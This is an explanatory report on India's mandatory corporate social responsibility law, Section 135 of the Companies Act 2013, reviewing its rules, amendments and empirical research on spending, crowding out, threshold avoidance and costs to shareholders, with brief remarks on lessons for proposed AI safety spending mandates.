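# Does Mandated Corporate Ethics Spending Work? India's CSR Law and Its Lessons for AI Safety

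## What does India's law require, and how can we tell substance from compliance theater?

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is company activity meant to benefit society, such as a bank paying for a village clinic or a cement maker funding scholarships. It is voluntary in most countries, but Section 135 of India's Companies Act 2013, in force since April 2014, requires large and profitable companies to spend at least 2% of their average net profit on social causes and to report on what they did. It was one of the first laws of its kind. Because it covers some companies but not others very like them, scholars have been able to study its effects unusually closely.

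India's results are relevant to proposals that would make AI companies spend a set share of their budgets on safety or publish how they manage risk. These proposals depend on the assumption that compulsion changes what firms do. No government has run a mandatory AI safety budget long enough to test that, but India has run its CSR mandate for more than a decade. One large difference is that India mandates charity outside the business, while making an AI system safe is part of building it.

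### Who must spend, how much, and on what

Section 135 applies to any listed, private or foreign-owned company that operates in India and has a net profit of at least Rs 5 crore, a turnover (sales) of at least Rs 1,000 crore, or a net worth of at least Rs 500 crore. A crore is ten million, so the profit threshold is Rs 50 million, or about $625,000 at Rs 80 to the dollar. Net worth is roughly the capital that shareholders paid in plus the profits the company has kept.

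The profit threshold brings in the most companies. In *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, an early empirical study of the law, Dharmapala and Khanna (2016) estimated that about a quarter of Indian firms reach the turnover and net worth thresholds, while the profit threshold is near the median firm's profit. The law originally covered any company that reached a threshold "during any financial year" (Indian Kanoon, *Section 135 in The Companies Act, 2013*). A later amendment narrowed this to the preceding year, so one good year no longer keeps a company covered.

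A covered company's board must form a CSR committee of at least three directors, normally including one independent director. The committee drafts a CSR policy that sets out the kinds of project and the amounts to be spent. The board approves and publishes the policy, is responsible for carrying it out, and names the committee's members in its annual report. The board must also ensure that the company spends at least 2% of its average net profit over the previous three years. Since 2021, a company that must spend Rs 50 lakh (Rs 5 million) or less can skip the committee and have the full board do its work.

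A manufacturer that earned Rs 60 crore, Rs 80 crore and Rs 100 crore in three successive years would owe 2% of the Rs 80 crore average, or Rs 1.6 crore (about $200,000). If profit then fell 70% to Rs 30 crore, the average would fall only to Rs 70 crore and the next year's duty to Rs 1.4 crore. A company with steady profits of Rs 5 crore, exactly at the profit threshold, owes only Rs 10 lakh (about $12,500). A company that reaches the turnover threshold but loses money on average owes nothing.

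Schedule VII of the Act sets out a broad list of what counts as CSR, covering education, health, poverty relief, the environment, the arts, gender equality, technology incubators at public academic institutions, and certain government funds and programs. The ministry's rules exclude spending in the normal course of business, spending that benefits the company's own employees, money for political parties, and activity outside India. Since 2021 they have also excluded marketing and anything done to meet another legal obligation. Within those limits, the company chooses its causes and can run projects itself or pay an outside organization to run them.

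India's rules exclude spending on a company's normal business. If the same rule applied to AI, the cost of a developer testing its own model for dangerous behavior would not count as CSR spending, because the testing would be part of its normal business.

### From advice to obligation

India's CSR requirement began as voluntary guidelines, which the Ministry of Corporate Affairs, the administrator of company law, published in December 2009 to encourage firms to do more CSR. Khanna (2025), in *The Political Economy of India's Corporate Social Responsibility Reforms*, traces the guidelines to a period of political discontent. Many Indians felt that the market reforms of the early 1990s had enriched only a small part of society. In 2007, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had warned that rising executive pay amid inequality could cause social unrest. Then, in early 2009, it emerged that the controller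 of Satyam, the country's fourth-largest IT services firm, had apparently moved its main assets into entities that he and his relatives owned.

The guidelines changed little, and in August 2010 the press reported that the government planned to make CSR compulsory. Business groups objected that compulsion would spoil a voluntary practice. By December, the press reported that the government had retreated to a comply-or-explain rule, which requires a firm to either meet a target or publicly explain why it did not. Parliament passed that version in August 2013, and it first applied to the financial year ending in March 2015.

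Even then, comply-or-explain applied only to the 2% spending requirement, so a company could not excuse a missing committee or an unpublished policy by explaining it. The Act also did not specify what made an explanation acceptable or who would judge it. The penalty for a violation was small. Dharmapala and Khanna give it as Rs 10,000 for the first day and Rs 1,000 for each day after. Khanna's later chapter gives Rs 100,000 for the first day, but the lower figure matches Section 450 of the Act, the general penalty clause that both works cite.

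In 2019 Parliament tightened the rule to stop companies from keeping money they had failed to spend. Unspent money for a continuing project must now go into an Unspent Corporate Social Responsibility Account, and the company has three financial years to use it. Whatever remains goes to a fund listed in Schedule VII, such as the Prime Minister's relief fund. Unspent money not tied to a continuing project must go to such a fund within six months.

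Parliament also made failure to comply a crime. TaxGuru's *Section 135*, a summary on a tax-law site, lists penalties of up to three years in prison for company officials and a fine of Rs 50,000 to Rs 25 lakh. Companies protested loudly. The government held back the criminal provisions, and in January 2021 civil penalties replaced them.

The law caps civil penalties. A company in default pays twice the amount it should have transferred or Rs 1 crore, whichever is less, according to the amending clause printed in Indian Kanoon's *Amendment of section 135*. Each officer in default pays one-tenth of the amount the company should have transferred or Rs 2 lakh, whichever is less, according to the online text from India's institute of chartered accountants, ICAI. If the manufacturer above neither spent nor transferred its Rs 1.6 crore, twice that amount would be Rs 3.2 crore, so the company would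 pay the maximum of Rs 1 crore.

The penalty cap starts to bind once the missing sum passes Rs 50 lakh. A company that fails to hand over Rs 100 crore faces a penalty of at most 1% of that sum. The law's wording does not cancel the original debt, so the penalty comes on top of it, but it deters larger companies less. Tribunals have also imposed few penalties. The 2021 changes let a company that overspends set the excess against later years' obligations, which removes one reason to stop at exactly 2%.

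### Why a duty to spend and not a tax

A 2% tax would have been a simpler way to move 2% of profits into schools and clinics. In his chapter, Khanna finds that the government did not choose one for two reasons that work together.

Indian officials might have been worse than companies at collecting and spending the money. The government loses the vast majority of its tax enforcement cases, by Khanna's count, and some of the tax money might have disappeared as it passed through government departments. Company staff might also choose projects better, since their employer's reputation is at stake.

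The other reason is how the policy would look. The government had justified two decades of market reform by promising that a smaller state would leave ordinary people better off, and it wanted to reform further. By imposing a new tax, it would have effectively admitted that the benefits arrived only when the state stepped in, and made businesses doubt its commitment to reform. Clinics and schools with company names on them would instead suggest that the benefits came from business.

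Khanna leans toward appearances as the stronger motive in 2013, and his evidence favors that reading. Ministers at the time often spoke about inclusive growth and the threat to business without it, whereas press coverage and official discussion seldom mentioned efficiency. Later research on where the money went also found little sign that companies were using any special business skill. But this reading is an inference from speeches, timing and some informal conversations with officials, and no document sets out the government's reasoning on the tax option.

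The amendments then made the duty more like the tax that the government had avoided. Companies can no longer explain away a shortfall in spending, and leftover money goes to funds that are largely under government control. Khanna calls the result "comply-or-else". He suggests that by 2019 the government had a bigger majority and less need to make a point about markets. It had also become better at collecting money, partly because the national goods and services tax of 2017 created a paper trail for most transactions.

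The duty still differs from a tax because the company chooses how to spend the money. A manufacturer funding a clinic, for example, decides which village gets it, who builds it and how to describe it afterwards. The case for a spending duty rests on this discretion, because companies may know things that officials do not. But it also gives companies that want only to appear compliant far more ways to look generous without being so than a tax would.

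### The 2026 Bill

The government now wants to relax the law for smaller companies. The Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026, which the finance minister introduced on 23 March, would raise the profit threshold from Rs 5 crore to Rs 10 crore. It would also let the government later change the threshold on its own and exempt classes of company that meet conditions it sets. A joint committee of both houses reported on 3 August. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary* (2026), the committee recommended removing the power to revise the threshold. It accepted the Rs 10 crore figure but wanted only Parliament to grant exemptions, as The Pioneer's *Parliamentary panel suggests recommendations on corporate laws amendment bill* (2026) reported. The committee would also let small companies give goods instead of cash.

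Parliament appears not to have passed the Bill by early December 2026. Business Standard's *MCA proposes NFRA recruitment changes, deputation tenure may rise to 7 yrs* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 20 November, and the next session runs from 21 to 30 December, according to Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21* (2026). If the Bill passes, it will free many companies from the CSR duty, but charities will lose fairly little from each, since a firm with steady profits between Rs 5 crore and Rs 10 crore owes between Rs 10 lakh and Rs 20 lakh a year. The ministry is separately consulting on draft rules that would, among other things, make independent studies of CSR projects voluntary.

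### Compliance theater

Compliance theater means meeting a rule's visible requirements without producing the result lawmakers wanted. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a similar pattern in their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organizations keep adopting offices, plans and procedures that do little for their daily work because outsiders reward them for looking properly run. For example, a school with certified teachers and an approved curriculum attracts money and trust whether or not its pupils learn much.

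The approved forms often get in the way of the work, though, and sometimes contradict one another. Organizations cope by keeping the forms separate from the work. Managers maintain the formal structure for outsiders to see, staff work much as before, and nobody inspects closely, because inspection would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling and did not regard it as fraud. The people involved may be sincere, and the gap can persist for years because they trust one another to act in good faith.

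Section 135 seems to fit the theory. It directly requires a committee, a policy, a percentage and a report, and a company can produce all four without much thought for the village. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, reviewing this research in 2012, described another kind of decoupling that is harder to spot, in which an organization carries out a policy faithfully but the policy fails to achieve its purpose. Our manufacturer might honestly spend all of its Rs 1.6 crore on classrooms that stand empty because the state never sends teachers.

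Five tests help to separate substance from theater. Each one picks out a different way for the manufacturer's Rs 1.6 crore to go wrong.

1. Does reported spending rise? The company's annual report might show Rs 40 lakh of CSR before the law and Rs 1.6 crore after it. This is the easiest thing to check and the weakest evidence.
2. Does the company really spend the money? It might pay the Rs 1.6 crore to a friendly charity that quietly returns most of it.
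3. Is the spending additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the law? The company might relabel gifts it already made. Compulsion can even reduce giving, if a firm that used to give 3% decides that 2% is now the respectable amount. Economists call a fall in voluntary effort of this kind crowding out.
4. Does the spending help people? This takes evidence from the clinic or the school, and a company's accounts cannot supply it.
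5. Does the firm's own conduct change? The manufacturer might fund a clinic downstream of its factory and go on releasing waste into the river. If it uses the clinic to look cleaner than it is, that is greenwashing.

The test of the firm's own conduct goes beyond what Section 135 requires. The law covers projects outside the business, so a company that pollutes while funding clinics can still comply with it. The test belongs on the list because most people want an AI safety law to govern companies' conduct, and a law that requires spending on good works without regulating conduct would be a poor model.

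Khanna's history raises a more awkward problem for the idea of compliance theater. If the government wanted companies to be seen sharing their gains, then a well-photographed school opening served part of the law's purpose, whether or not the company would have built the school anyway. Some of what looks like theater may therefore have been intended. The five tests judge the law by its public promise to benefit society. That is the fairer standard for anyone thinking of copying the law, but it is stricter than the one some of its designers may have had in mind.

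### How researchers isolate the law's effect

Spending might have risen after 2014 even without Section 135, because profits grew and CSR came into fashion worldwide. To find the law's effect, researchers have to estimate what covered companies would have done without it. Two methods for doing this recur in the research.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in firms that the law covers with the change in firms that it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of firms reporting any CSR rises from 20% to 70% among covered firms and from 10% to 20% among uncovered firms. Researchers would take the uncovered firms' 10-point rise as the general trend and attribute the remaining 40 points of the covered firms' 50-point rise to the law. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. That may not be true, because covered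 firms are bigger and more profitable, so researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel in the years before the law.

Most Indian firms did not have to disclose CSR spending until the law took effect. Dharmapala and Khanna, who applied the method to the years 2012 to 2015, counted missing figures as zero, so a company that had given for years without disclosing it would look like a new giver once it began to report. As a check, they collected figures by hand for the 100 largest firms, which the securities regulator had already required to disclose their spending in the year before the law.

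Regression discontinuity compares firms just below the profit threshold with firms just above it. A firm that earned Rs 4.9 crore is much like one that earned Rs 5.1 crore, but the law covers only the second. Researchers fit one curve to the firms below the threshold and another to those above it, giving the nearest firms the most weight, and measure the gap between the curves at the threshold. If nothing else changes there, the gap is the law's effect. Dharmapala and Khanna support this assumption by noting that no other requirement of Indian company law began at the CSR thresholds. They applied the method to share prices to see how investors valued firms on either side when news of the mandate broke.

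The comparison is weaker if companies can choose which side of the profit threshold they fall on. A firm heading for a profit of Rs 5.1 crore can delay some income or bring forward a cost and report Rs 4.9 crore. If many firms did this, there would be a cluster just below the threshold, known as bunching, and the firms there would no longer be a fair match for those just above. A firm below the profit threshold may also fall under the law through its turnover or net worth, which weakens the comparison slightly.

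The method also measures the effect only at the threshold, where a company owes about Rs 10 lakh a year and running a CSR committee may be more of a burden than the spending itself. The result may not hold for companies that owe a thousand times as much. Both methods are also only as reliable as their data, which companies mostly report themselves. They are best suited to testing whether spending is additional, while finding out whether a clinic treats anyone requires visiting it.

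## Did the law make firms spend more, and what did it cost them?

Reported CSR spending rose sharply once Section 135 took effect, mostly because companies that had given little or nothing began to give. Companies that had given more than 2% cut back toward that level, which offset part of the increase. The cost to shareholders is less certain. Early share-price studies found losses, but newer work on sales and investment suggests gains.

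### How far spending rose

Dharmapala and Khanna used Prowess, a database of Indian company accounts, to follow nearly 4,000 firms from 2012 to 2015, the law's first year. Covered firms became about 33 percentage points more likely to report any CSR spending, relative to uncovered firms. Average spending per covered firm rose by about Rs 6 million ($75,000), or 9% of the 2014 average among firms that gave.

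Smaller companies responded much less. Among firms with profits below Rs 100 million, the chance of any CSR spending rose by only about 5 percentage points, from a base of about 8%. Many of the newly covered companies were this small, and most of them apparently still reported nothing in the first year.

Missing data affect the two estimates differently. Prowess had no single entry for CSR, so Dharmapala and Khanna added firms' social and community spending to their environmental spending. In 2014, only 893 of the 4,628 firms in the database reported figures for these entries, and the rest were counted as zeros. The rise in average spending does not depend on those zeros, since it grew to Rs 9.7 million when Dharmapala and Khanna kept only the 915 firms with actual figures. The 33-point jump is less certain because it may include firms that had merely begun to report their spending. Dharmapala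 and Khanna defend the zeros with anecdotal evidence that smaller Indian firms seldom did any CSR, but some of the jump probably comes from better reporting.

They also compared firms on either side of the profit threshold in 2015 and found a difference in spending of Rs 2.7 million. That figure is hard to believe, because a firm at the threshold owes only about Rs 1 million. They warn that a few unusual companies may explain the difference.

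The best data come from the 100 largest firms, where disclosure was already compulsory. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 of them, which together spent Rs 30.6 billion in 2014 and Rs 35.6 billion in 2015, a rise of 16%. The increase is modest, but large firms were also the most likely to have been giving already. Growth continued after that first year. In *When Private Firms Provide Public Goods*, Cramer, Gadenne and Pinardon-Touati (2025) found that total CSR spending in company accounts had roughly tripled by 2019.

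### Did the average company reach 2%?

Estimates of how much firms spent differ. In *Incentives for corporate social responsibility in India*, Bansal, Khanna and Sydlowski (2021) estimated from data on 39,736 firms that those covered by the law spent an average of 1% of profit in 2015 and 2016, half the law's 2% target. Cramer and colleagues found that covered firms spent an average of 2.3% by 2019.

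Timing probably explains most of the gap. Bansal and colleagues' data end in the law's second year, when companies were still setting up committees and looking for projects. Cramer and colleagues estimate the law's effect at 1 percentage point of profit in its first year, close to Bansal and colleagues' estimate, and at nearly 1.5 points by 2019. Firm size may matter too. A panel of nearly 40,000 firms probably includes many small companies, which responded least in Dharmapala and Khanna's data, whereas Prowess covers large firms better.

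The choice of profit figure also changes the average. Cramer and colleagues divide spending by average profit over three years, much as the law does. *Impact of adopting mandatory CSR regulations in India on total CSR spending* (Samanta, Guha and Mukherjee, 2022) divides it by a single year's profit after tax, which makes the average vary widely from year to year. It was 1.5% in 2014, 2.87% in 2015, 1.74% in 2016, 3.22% in 2017 and 2.26% in 2018. In 2007 it was negative, which is possible only because loss-making firms have negative ratios. The paper's test for a lasting break in the trend is more informative than any one of these averages. When the test allowed a single break between 2002 and 2019, the break came in 2014.

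| Study | Firms | Year | Profit figure | Average CSR spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Covered firms in a panel of 39,736 | 2015–2016 | Profit | About 1% |
| Dharmapala and Khanna | 55 of the 100 largest | 2015 | Net profit | About 1.6% |
| Samanta and colleagues | Firms in a panel of 6,160 | 2018 | Same year's profit after tax | 2.26% |
| Cramer and colleagues | Covered firms in Prowess | 2019 | Three-year average profit | 2.3% |

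An average above 2% does not mean that the typical company complied, because one firm that spends 6% of its profit can offset several that spend 1%.

### Generous firms cut back

After the law set a 2% minimum, some firms that had been spending more cut back toward it. Of Dharmapala and Khanna's 55 large firms, 45 had spent less than 2% of profit in 2014 and ten had spent at least that much. In the law's first year, the 45 raised their average from 0.8% to 1.5%, while the ten cut theirs from 2.7% to 2.2%. The 45 added Rs 8.5 billion and the ten cut Rs 3.4 billion, offsetting 40% of the increase. The cuts were this large because the ten firms had accounted for more than half of the group's spending.

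Some of this might have happened without the law, since a company that gives an unusually large amount in one year tends to give less in the next. Dharmapala and Khanna tested that explanation on the 45 firms and found that those spending between 1% and 2% raised their spending by about 0.4 percentage points. If companies had simply been drifting back to the group's average of about 1%, these firms should have cut it. The firms' ratios varied widely in 2014, and in 2015 many of them clustered at 2%. *Regulation-induced CSR* (Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu, 2022) found the same cluster, and only in the years after the law. Still, ten firms over two years is limited evidence of crowding out.

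*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) covers firms' CSR spending for about five years on each side of the law. Tantri gives the main figures in a summary for the Indian School of Business, *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (2023). Firms that had spent less than 2% of profit on CSR before the law raised their spending from 0.7% to 2.2% of profit, while firms that had spent more than 2% cut theirs from 10.8% to 3.6%.

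The second change overstates the law's effect. Generous firms that the law did not cover also cut their spending drastically after 2014. A firm can look generous because a bad year shrank its profit, and its spending as a share of profit then falls when profit recovers. Rajgopal and Tantri therefore compared generous firms that the law covered with generous firms that it did not. The difference between the two groups fell by Rs 7.87 million, or 29.78% of average spending before the law. This is the best available estimate of crowding out, but it may be too low, because the uncovered firms also had a reason to cut back if compulsory giving by others made voluntary giving less impressive.

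Published figures for this result vary. Columbia Business School, where Rajgopal is a scholar, used an early draft to report a 67% fall, which matches the raw drop from 10.8% to 3.6%. It later gave 33% in *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022). Chhaochharia and colleagues cite a fall of 27.8%, or Rs 26.42 million. But Rs 7.87 million is 29.8% of Rs 26.42 million, so they appear to have mistaken the starting average for the fall. The Columbia brief also wrongly states that the law reduced total CSR spending. Only the generous firms cut theirs, while Tantri reports that overall spending rose 82%, and the other data sets also show a rise.

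### Why generosity fell

Rajgopal and Tantri's explanation is that voluntary giving had worked as a signal. A customer or lender cannot easily see whether a company is well run and honest, but can see that it voluntarily pays for schools. Once the law makes every large company pay for schools, customers and lenders learn much less from the spending. Dharmapala and Khanna give the example of a firm that used to spend 4% of its profit on CSR while less scrupulous rivals spent nothing. After the rivals move to 2%, the firm might have to spend 8% to stand out as clearly as before. It may decide this is not worth the money and spend 2% like everyone else.

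The generous firms' other behavior fits this account. Their advertising spending rose by 24.85% after the law, an increase about equal to their cut in CSR spending. They also published less about their CSR, and what they published had fewer words suggesting virtue or good products. One executive told the *Guardian* in 2016 that charitable giving had once built the company's reputation, but "now it's just about legal compliance".

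Companies can also move their spending toward a number written into law without meaning to signal anything. Dharmapala and Khanna point to a 1993 American tax rule that capped the deduction for executive pay at $1 million, unless the pay depended on performance. Some companies that had been paying their chief executives less than $1 million raised their salaries to that amount. The 2% figure may have influenced Indian boards in the same way.

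Compulsion may also have weakened firms' wish to give. Bansal and colleagues found that firms did more CSR when their peers did, and that this influence shrank after the law. They conclude that outside pressure displaced inner motives. But the influence may also have shrunk because most large firms moved toward the same percentage, so peers differed less from one another and a firm had less to imitate.

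Tantri adds some practical reasons. The law brought compliance costs and closer board approval, which made extra projects slower and more expensive. Companies also found it awkward to split a single project between the compulsory 2% and voluntary spending.

Some companies still gave more than the law required. In the year to March 2024, 765 companies spent at least twice what they owed, according to *CSRs Next act* (2025) by the consulting firm Sattva. In *The India CSR Outlook 2025* (2025), Sattva also counted 379 companies that gave a combined Rs 808 crore with no legal duty to give. Sattva sees a strengthening culture of voluntary giving, but the data are also consistent with the law pulling spending toward 2%, since only 17% of the companies that overspent did so by 25% or more. Some of the overspending may be early payment, because companies can now count an excess toward what they owe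 in later years. A company that owes only Rs 10 lakh can also spend twice that on one modest project.

Khanna's 2025 chapter on the law's politics reports a more hopeful argument from recent research, that firms already spending more than 2% are likely to spend even more if the law leaves them enough choice. Rajgopal and Tantri's long comparison is evidence against this for the years they studied.

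The law could also crowd out private giving. Most Indian firms have a controlling owner, often a family, who may give less of their own money when the firm has to give more. Dharmapala and Khanna could not measure this because they could not link company accounts to owners' personal donations. They think it unlikely in medium-sized firms, because owners whose companies gave nothing before 2014 either cared little for charity or did not treat company and private giving as interchangeable. The argument is weaker for the big business families, whose companies often gave before the law.

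### Advertising went up in some firms and down in others

Dharmapala and Khanna found that covered firms became less likely to advertise at all once the law took effect, whereas Rajgopal and Tantri found that the formerly generous firms advertised more. These results are compatible because firms gave different amounts before the law. A company that funds its first clinic because of the law gains some goodwill and can cut some advertising, while a company that already funded one voluntarily may advertise more to replace the goodwill it loses when the spending becomes mandatory. Both patterns suggest that Indian companies used CSR and advertising for similar purposes.

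The first half of this evidence is weaker. Dharmapala and Khanna measured whether firms advertised, not how much, and among smaller firms the fall was about the same size but not statistically significant. The 2021 ban on counting marketing as CSR should also have made replacing advertising with CSR less attractive.

### Staying below the threshold

Some companies near the profit threshold may have avoided the duty. Dharmapala and Khanna found slightly more firms just below Rs 50 million than just above it in 2015, but the data were too noisy to establish that firms were keeping their profits under the threshold to avoid the duty. They noted that lowering reported profit has its own costs, and that a growing firm could stay under the threshold for only a few years.

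Gangopadhyay and Homroy (2022), in *Do social policies foster innovation?*, studied listed firms from 2010 to 2019 and found a clear cluster of firms just below the profit threshold after the law, but not before it. They argue that earlier researchers missed it because they studied only the law's first effects, before firms had time to adjust. They found no cluster at the turnover and net worth thresholds, which makes sense because a company can raise its costs more easily than it can shed sales or assets.

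The firms in the cluster lowered their profit partly by spending more on research. Those reporting between Rs 40 million and Rs 49 million raised their research and development spending by 3.1% relative to firms further below the line, with no significant change in staff, energy or administrative costs. Gangopadhyay and Homroy value the increase at Rs 11.16 million per firm, but they apply the percentage to the average research budget of all listed firms. Firms in this profit range spend about Rs 37 million on research, so the increase is about Rs 1.1 million, close to the roughly Rs 1 million that such a firm would owe in CSR. The firm spends about the same either way, but it keeps the benefit of the research. The increase came from firms with a record of innovation, and those that spent more on research filed on average 1.3 more patent applications and announced about two more products.

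Bansal and Kumar (2021), in *Forcing responsibility?*, found that companies also used their accounts to avoid the other two thresholds. Firms near the turnover threshold recorded operating revenue as non-operating revenue, which lowers turnover without changing profit. Firms near the net worth and profit thresholds lowered their reported earnings. This seems to conflict with the lack of clusters at the turnover and net worth thresholds, but companies may do it too rarely to produce visible clusters.

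Charities lose little money when firms avoid the spending requirement, because those firms owe so little. If 500 companies each avoided paying Rs 10 lakh a year, the loss would be Rs 50 crore a year. Avoidance does more harm to research, because it weakens comparisons of firms on either side of the law's threshold.

### What it cost shareholders

A company's share price should fall when investors learn of a new cost. Researchers measure the fall by estimating how the share would have moved with the rest of the market and attributing the difference between that and its actual movement to the news. In Dharmapala and Khanna's model, a firm that gains nothing from CSR and would otherwise spend nothing on it loses x + k in value under a mandate, where x is the compulsory spending and k is the cost of the committee, the consultants and the reporting. If such a firm must spend 2% of its profit every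 year, it should therefore lose at least about 2% of its value. A smaller loss would mean that CSR brings the firm some benefit.

Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, estimated that the stock prices of firms the law forced to spend fell by an average of 4.1%, about twice the benchmark, which excludes compliance costs.

Dharmapala and Khanna's working paper finds a smaller, less certain loss. On 6 August 2010, when the press first reported the plan, firms just above the profit threshold lost 3.3% of their value relative to firms just below it. A simpler regression gave 2.6%. If the news had no effect, chance would produce results this large about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. Dharmapala and Khanna found no comparable drop at invented thresholds of Rs 100 million and Rs 150 million, which supports their reading.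 Affected shares rose 1.2% in December 2010 on news that the government would let companies explain instead of spending, but that movement was too noisy to mean much.

Investors in August 2010 were also reacting to a stricter rule than the one Parliament passed. They may have feared other costs besides the 2%. Dharmapala and Khanna estimate that firms that spent nothing on CSR in 2015 still lost about 1%, which they attribute largely to paperwork and management time.

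Manchiraju and Rajgopal's journal article reports the 4.1% loss. The abstract of Dharmapala and Khanna's 2018 journal article keeps the results on spending, advertising and firms' cuts toward 2%, but no longer mentions share prices. The evidence for a loss therefore comes mainly from Manchiraju and Rajgopal. Newer research described in Khanna's chapter uses different dates and finds that foreign firms and firms in controversial industries may have gained from the earliest announcement because it clarified what counted as CSR.

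Rajgopal and Tantri found that after the law, return on equity at the formerly generous firms fell by 11.51% and return on assets by 8.08%, both relative to earlier levels. They also studied share prices in July 2019, when the finance minister announced that breaking the CSR rules would become a crime. Share prices fell 1.2% at covered firms and 0.8% at generous firms, and those of the generous covered firms recovered when she reversed the decision in August. These price changes are better evidence of how investors felt about prosecuting directors than of what a spending rule costs.

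Newer studies of what happened inside firms are more favorable. Ghosh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Response to Corporate Social Responsibility*, tracked sales of individual products by Indian manufacturers from 2009 to 2018. Among firms that had spent less than 2% on CSR, they matched those covered by the law with similar exempt firms. Over five years, the covered firms' product sales rose 11.5% relative to the exempt firms', with the largest gains at firms that sell to consumers. Profitability and research spending rose too.

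The size of the sales gain is a reason for caution, because if giving away 2% of profit raises sales by 11.5%, Indian companies had been passing up a large, inexpensive gain for years. Dharmapala and Khanna found no robust effect on sales or return on assets in the first year, although they could not rule out a modest fall in returns. The law applies to larger firms, and matching may not account for every other reason they grew faster.

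The evidence on advertising is inconclusive. Manchiraju and Rajgopal found no loss in value among firms that advertised more, and Dharmapala and Khanna found the loss mostly among firms that did not advertise. But Ghosh and colleagues found the largest sales gains among firms that had advertised least. Investors in 2010 may have underestimated how much unknown companies could gain from their first good publicity. Alternatively, the groups may differ too much to compare, since many of the small firms near the threshold sell nothing directly to the public.

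Much of this evidence fits together if customers use CSR to judge a company. A law that puts everyone near 2% would then help firms that used to give little and hurt firms that used to stand out. Ghosh and colleagues studied the low spenders and found gains, while Rajgopal and Tantri studied the high spenders and found losses. No one has yet tested both groups with the same data and method, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

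Puri, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Good Deeds*, measured investment efficiency, meaning how closely a company's investment matches what its prospects justify. Among listed firms from 2011 to 2018, investment efficiency improved more in firms covered by the law than in similar firms that were exempt, and the improvement was stronger where institutional investors were present. They credit the law's committees and disclosures, which made it easier for outsiders to watch managers. If they are right, a law with these rules but without the 2% spending requirement might have produced much of the benefit.

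### Why firms complied with so little enforcement

Companies have had little reason to fear enforcement. Khanna's chapter finds few court cases about the CSR rules and fewer still that led to a penalty. In one that did, a company in its first year under the law had not met the committee requirement, spent the required money or explained why. It said it had not been prepared, and it paid a fine of Rs 100,000, or about $1,250. Other cases were about tax assessments or whether tobacco-related spending could count as CSR.

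Even so, Sattva reports that almost 69% of reporting companies spent at least the required amount in the year to March 2024, the highest share so far. The rest fell short by a total of Rs 6,611 crore (about $830 million), while some companies spent more than required, by a total of Rs 3,159 crore. The 69% excludes companies that should have reported but did not, so true compliance may be lower. Some of the shortfall is probably legal, though, because companies may hold money for a continuing project for up to three years.

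Compliance was easier in the early years because a company could explain instead of spending. Of 53 large firms with usable data in 2015, only about a third spent 2% or more, and almost all the others gave reasons. Dharmapala and Khanna found these reasons weak. Companies wrote that the rule was new or that they had not had time to find good causes, and several promised to make up the shortfall later.

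Until the 2019 amendment, companies could legally spend less than 2% if they explained why, yet average spending among covered firms had risen past 2% by then. Fear of fines cannot explain that rise, so firms must have had some other reason to spend more.

Publicity is the most plausible reason firms complied. The law requires companies to report each project and what it cost, and the government puts the figures online. Cramer and colleagues suggest that these reports, together with the public framing of CSR as a contribution to national development, may have encouraged compliance in the way enforcement usually does. A board can blame its first shortfall on the rule being new, but that excuse is less convincing in the third year, when competitors can point to schools they have funded. Dharmapala and Khanna add that India's business press would be eager to expose a company that claimed money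 it had not spent. However, no one has separated the effect of publicity from that of habit or a new norm, and the 2% figure may have persuaded some boards simply because it was in the law.

Complying also cost firms little. A company that owes 2% of its profit can pay without changing how it runs its business, and it chooses the cause. The spending may win it customers or the goodwill of a local official. But wanting political favor can also lead firms to comply less. Khanna's chapter cites research finding that, around elections, firms with opaque ownership or headquarters in more corrupt states are less likely to meet their CSR targets and tend to give more money to politicians.

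## Where did the money go?

Most CSR money goes to education and health, and India's richer states receive far more of it per person than its poorer ones. Companies choose both the cause and the place, so these patterns mostly reflect their decisions.

### How much companies spend

Companies spent Rs 10,066 crore on CSR in 2014–15, the law's first year, according to *Assessment of Companies under CSR* (2025), a written reply to Parliament from the Ministry of Corporate Affairs. A later ministry reply, *Disclosure of CSR Expenditure by Companies on CSR Portal* (2025), gives a total of Rs 34,909 crore for 2023–24. UNI's *India Inc's spending on CSR hits Rs 40,794 cr in FY2024-25* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Fulcrum counted Rs 40,794 crore (about $5.1 billion) from 29,546 companies for 2024–25. Companies have spent about Rs 2.61 lakh crore, or roughly $33 billion, since the law began.

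That is growth of about 15% a year before inflation. Much of it would have happened even if companies had not changed their behavior, because required spending is a percentage of profit and profits rose. The latest figures also tend to grow as late filings arrive. The ministry's total for 2022–23 rose from Rs 29,988 crore in the earlier reply to Rs 30,932 crore in the later one.

Some widely quoted figures are much lower because they cover only companies listed on a stock exchange. Those companies spent Rs 22,563 crore in 2024–25 (The New Indian Express, *CSR spending surges 17.5% to Rs 22,563 crore in FY25*, 2026), a little over half of the total.

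UNI reports that the top ten companies spent 17% of the 2024–25 total, led by Reliance Industries with Rs 1,309 crore. The average project cost Rs 56 lakh, or about $70,000. *Private pocketbooks for public goods* (Singh, 2025), which compares companies' CSR choices with the government's, estimates that total CSR spending in 2023–24 equalled about 0.8% of the central government's budget.

### Which causes companies choose

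The ministry's two replies break down the money by cause, using the categories companies choose when they file. The table shows amounts in crores of rupees, with each cause's share of the year's total in brackets.

| Cause | 2014–15 | 2020–21 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 2,589 (26%) | 6,693 (26%) | 12,135 (35%) |
| Health care | 1,848 (18%) | 7,326 (28%) | 7,151 (20%) |
| Livelihoods and vocational skills | 557 (6%) | 1,657 (6%) | 3,757 (11%) |
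| Environmental sustainability | 774 (8%) | 1,030 (4%) | 2,430 (7%) |
| Rural development | 1,059 (11%) | 1,851 (7%) | 2,408 (7%) |
| Hunger, poverty and malnutrition | 275 (3%) | 1,408 (5%) | 1,234 (4%) |
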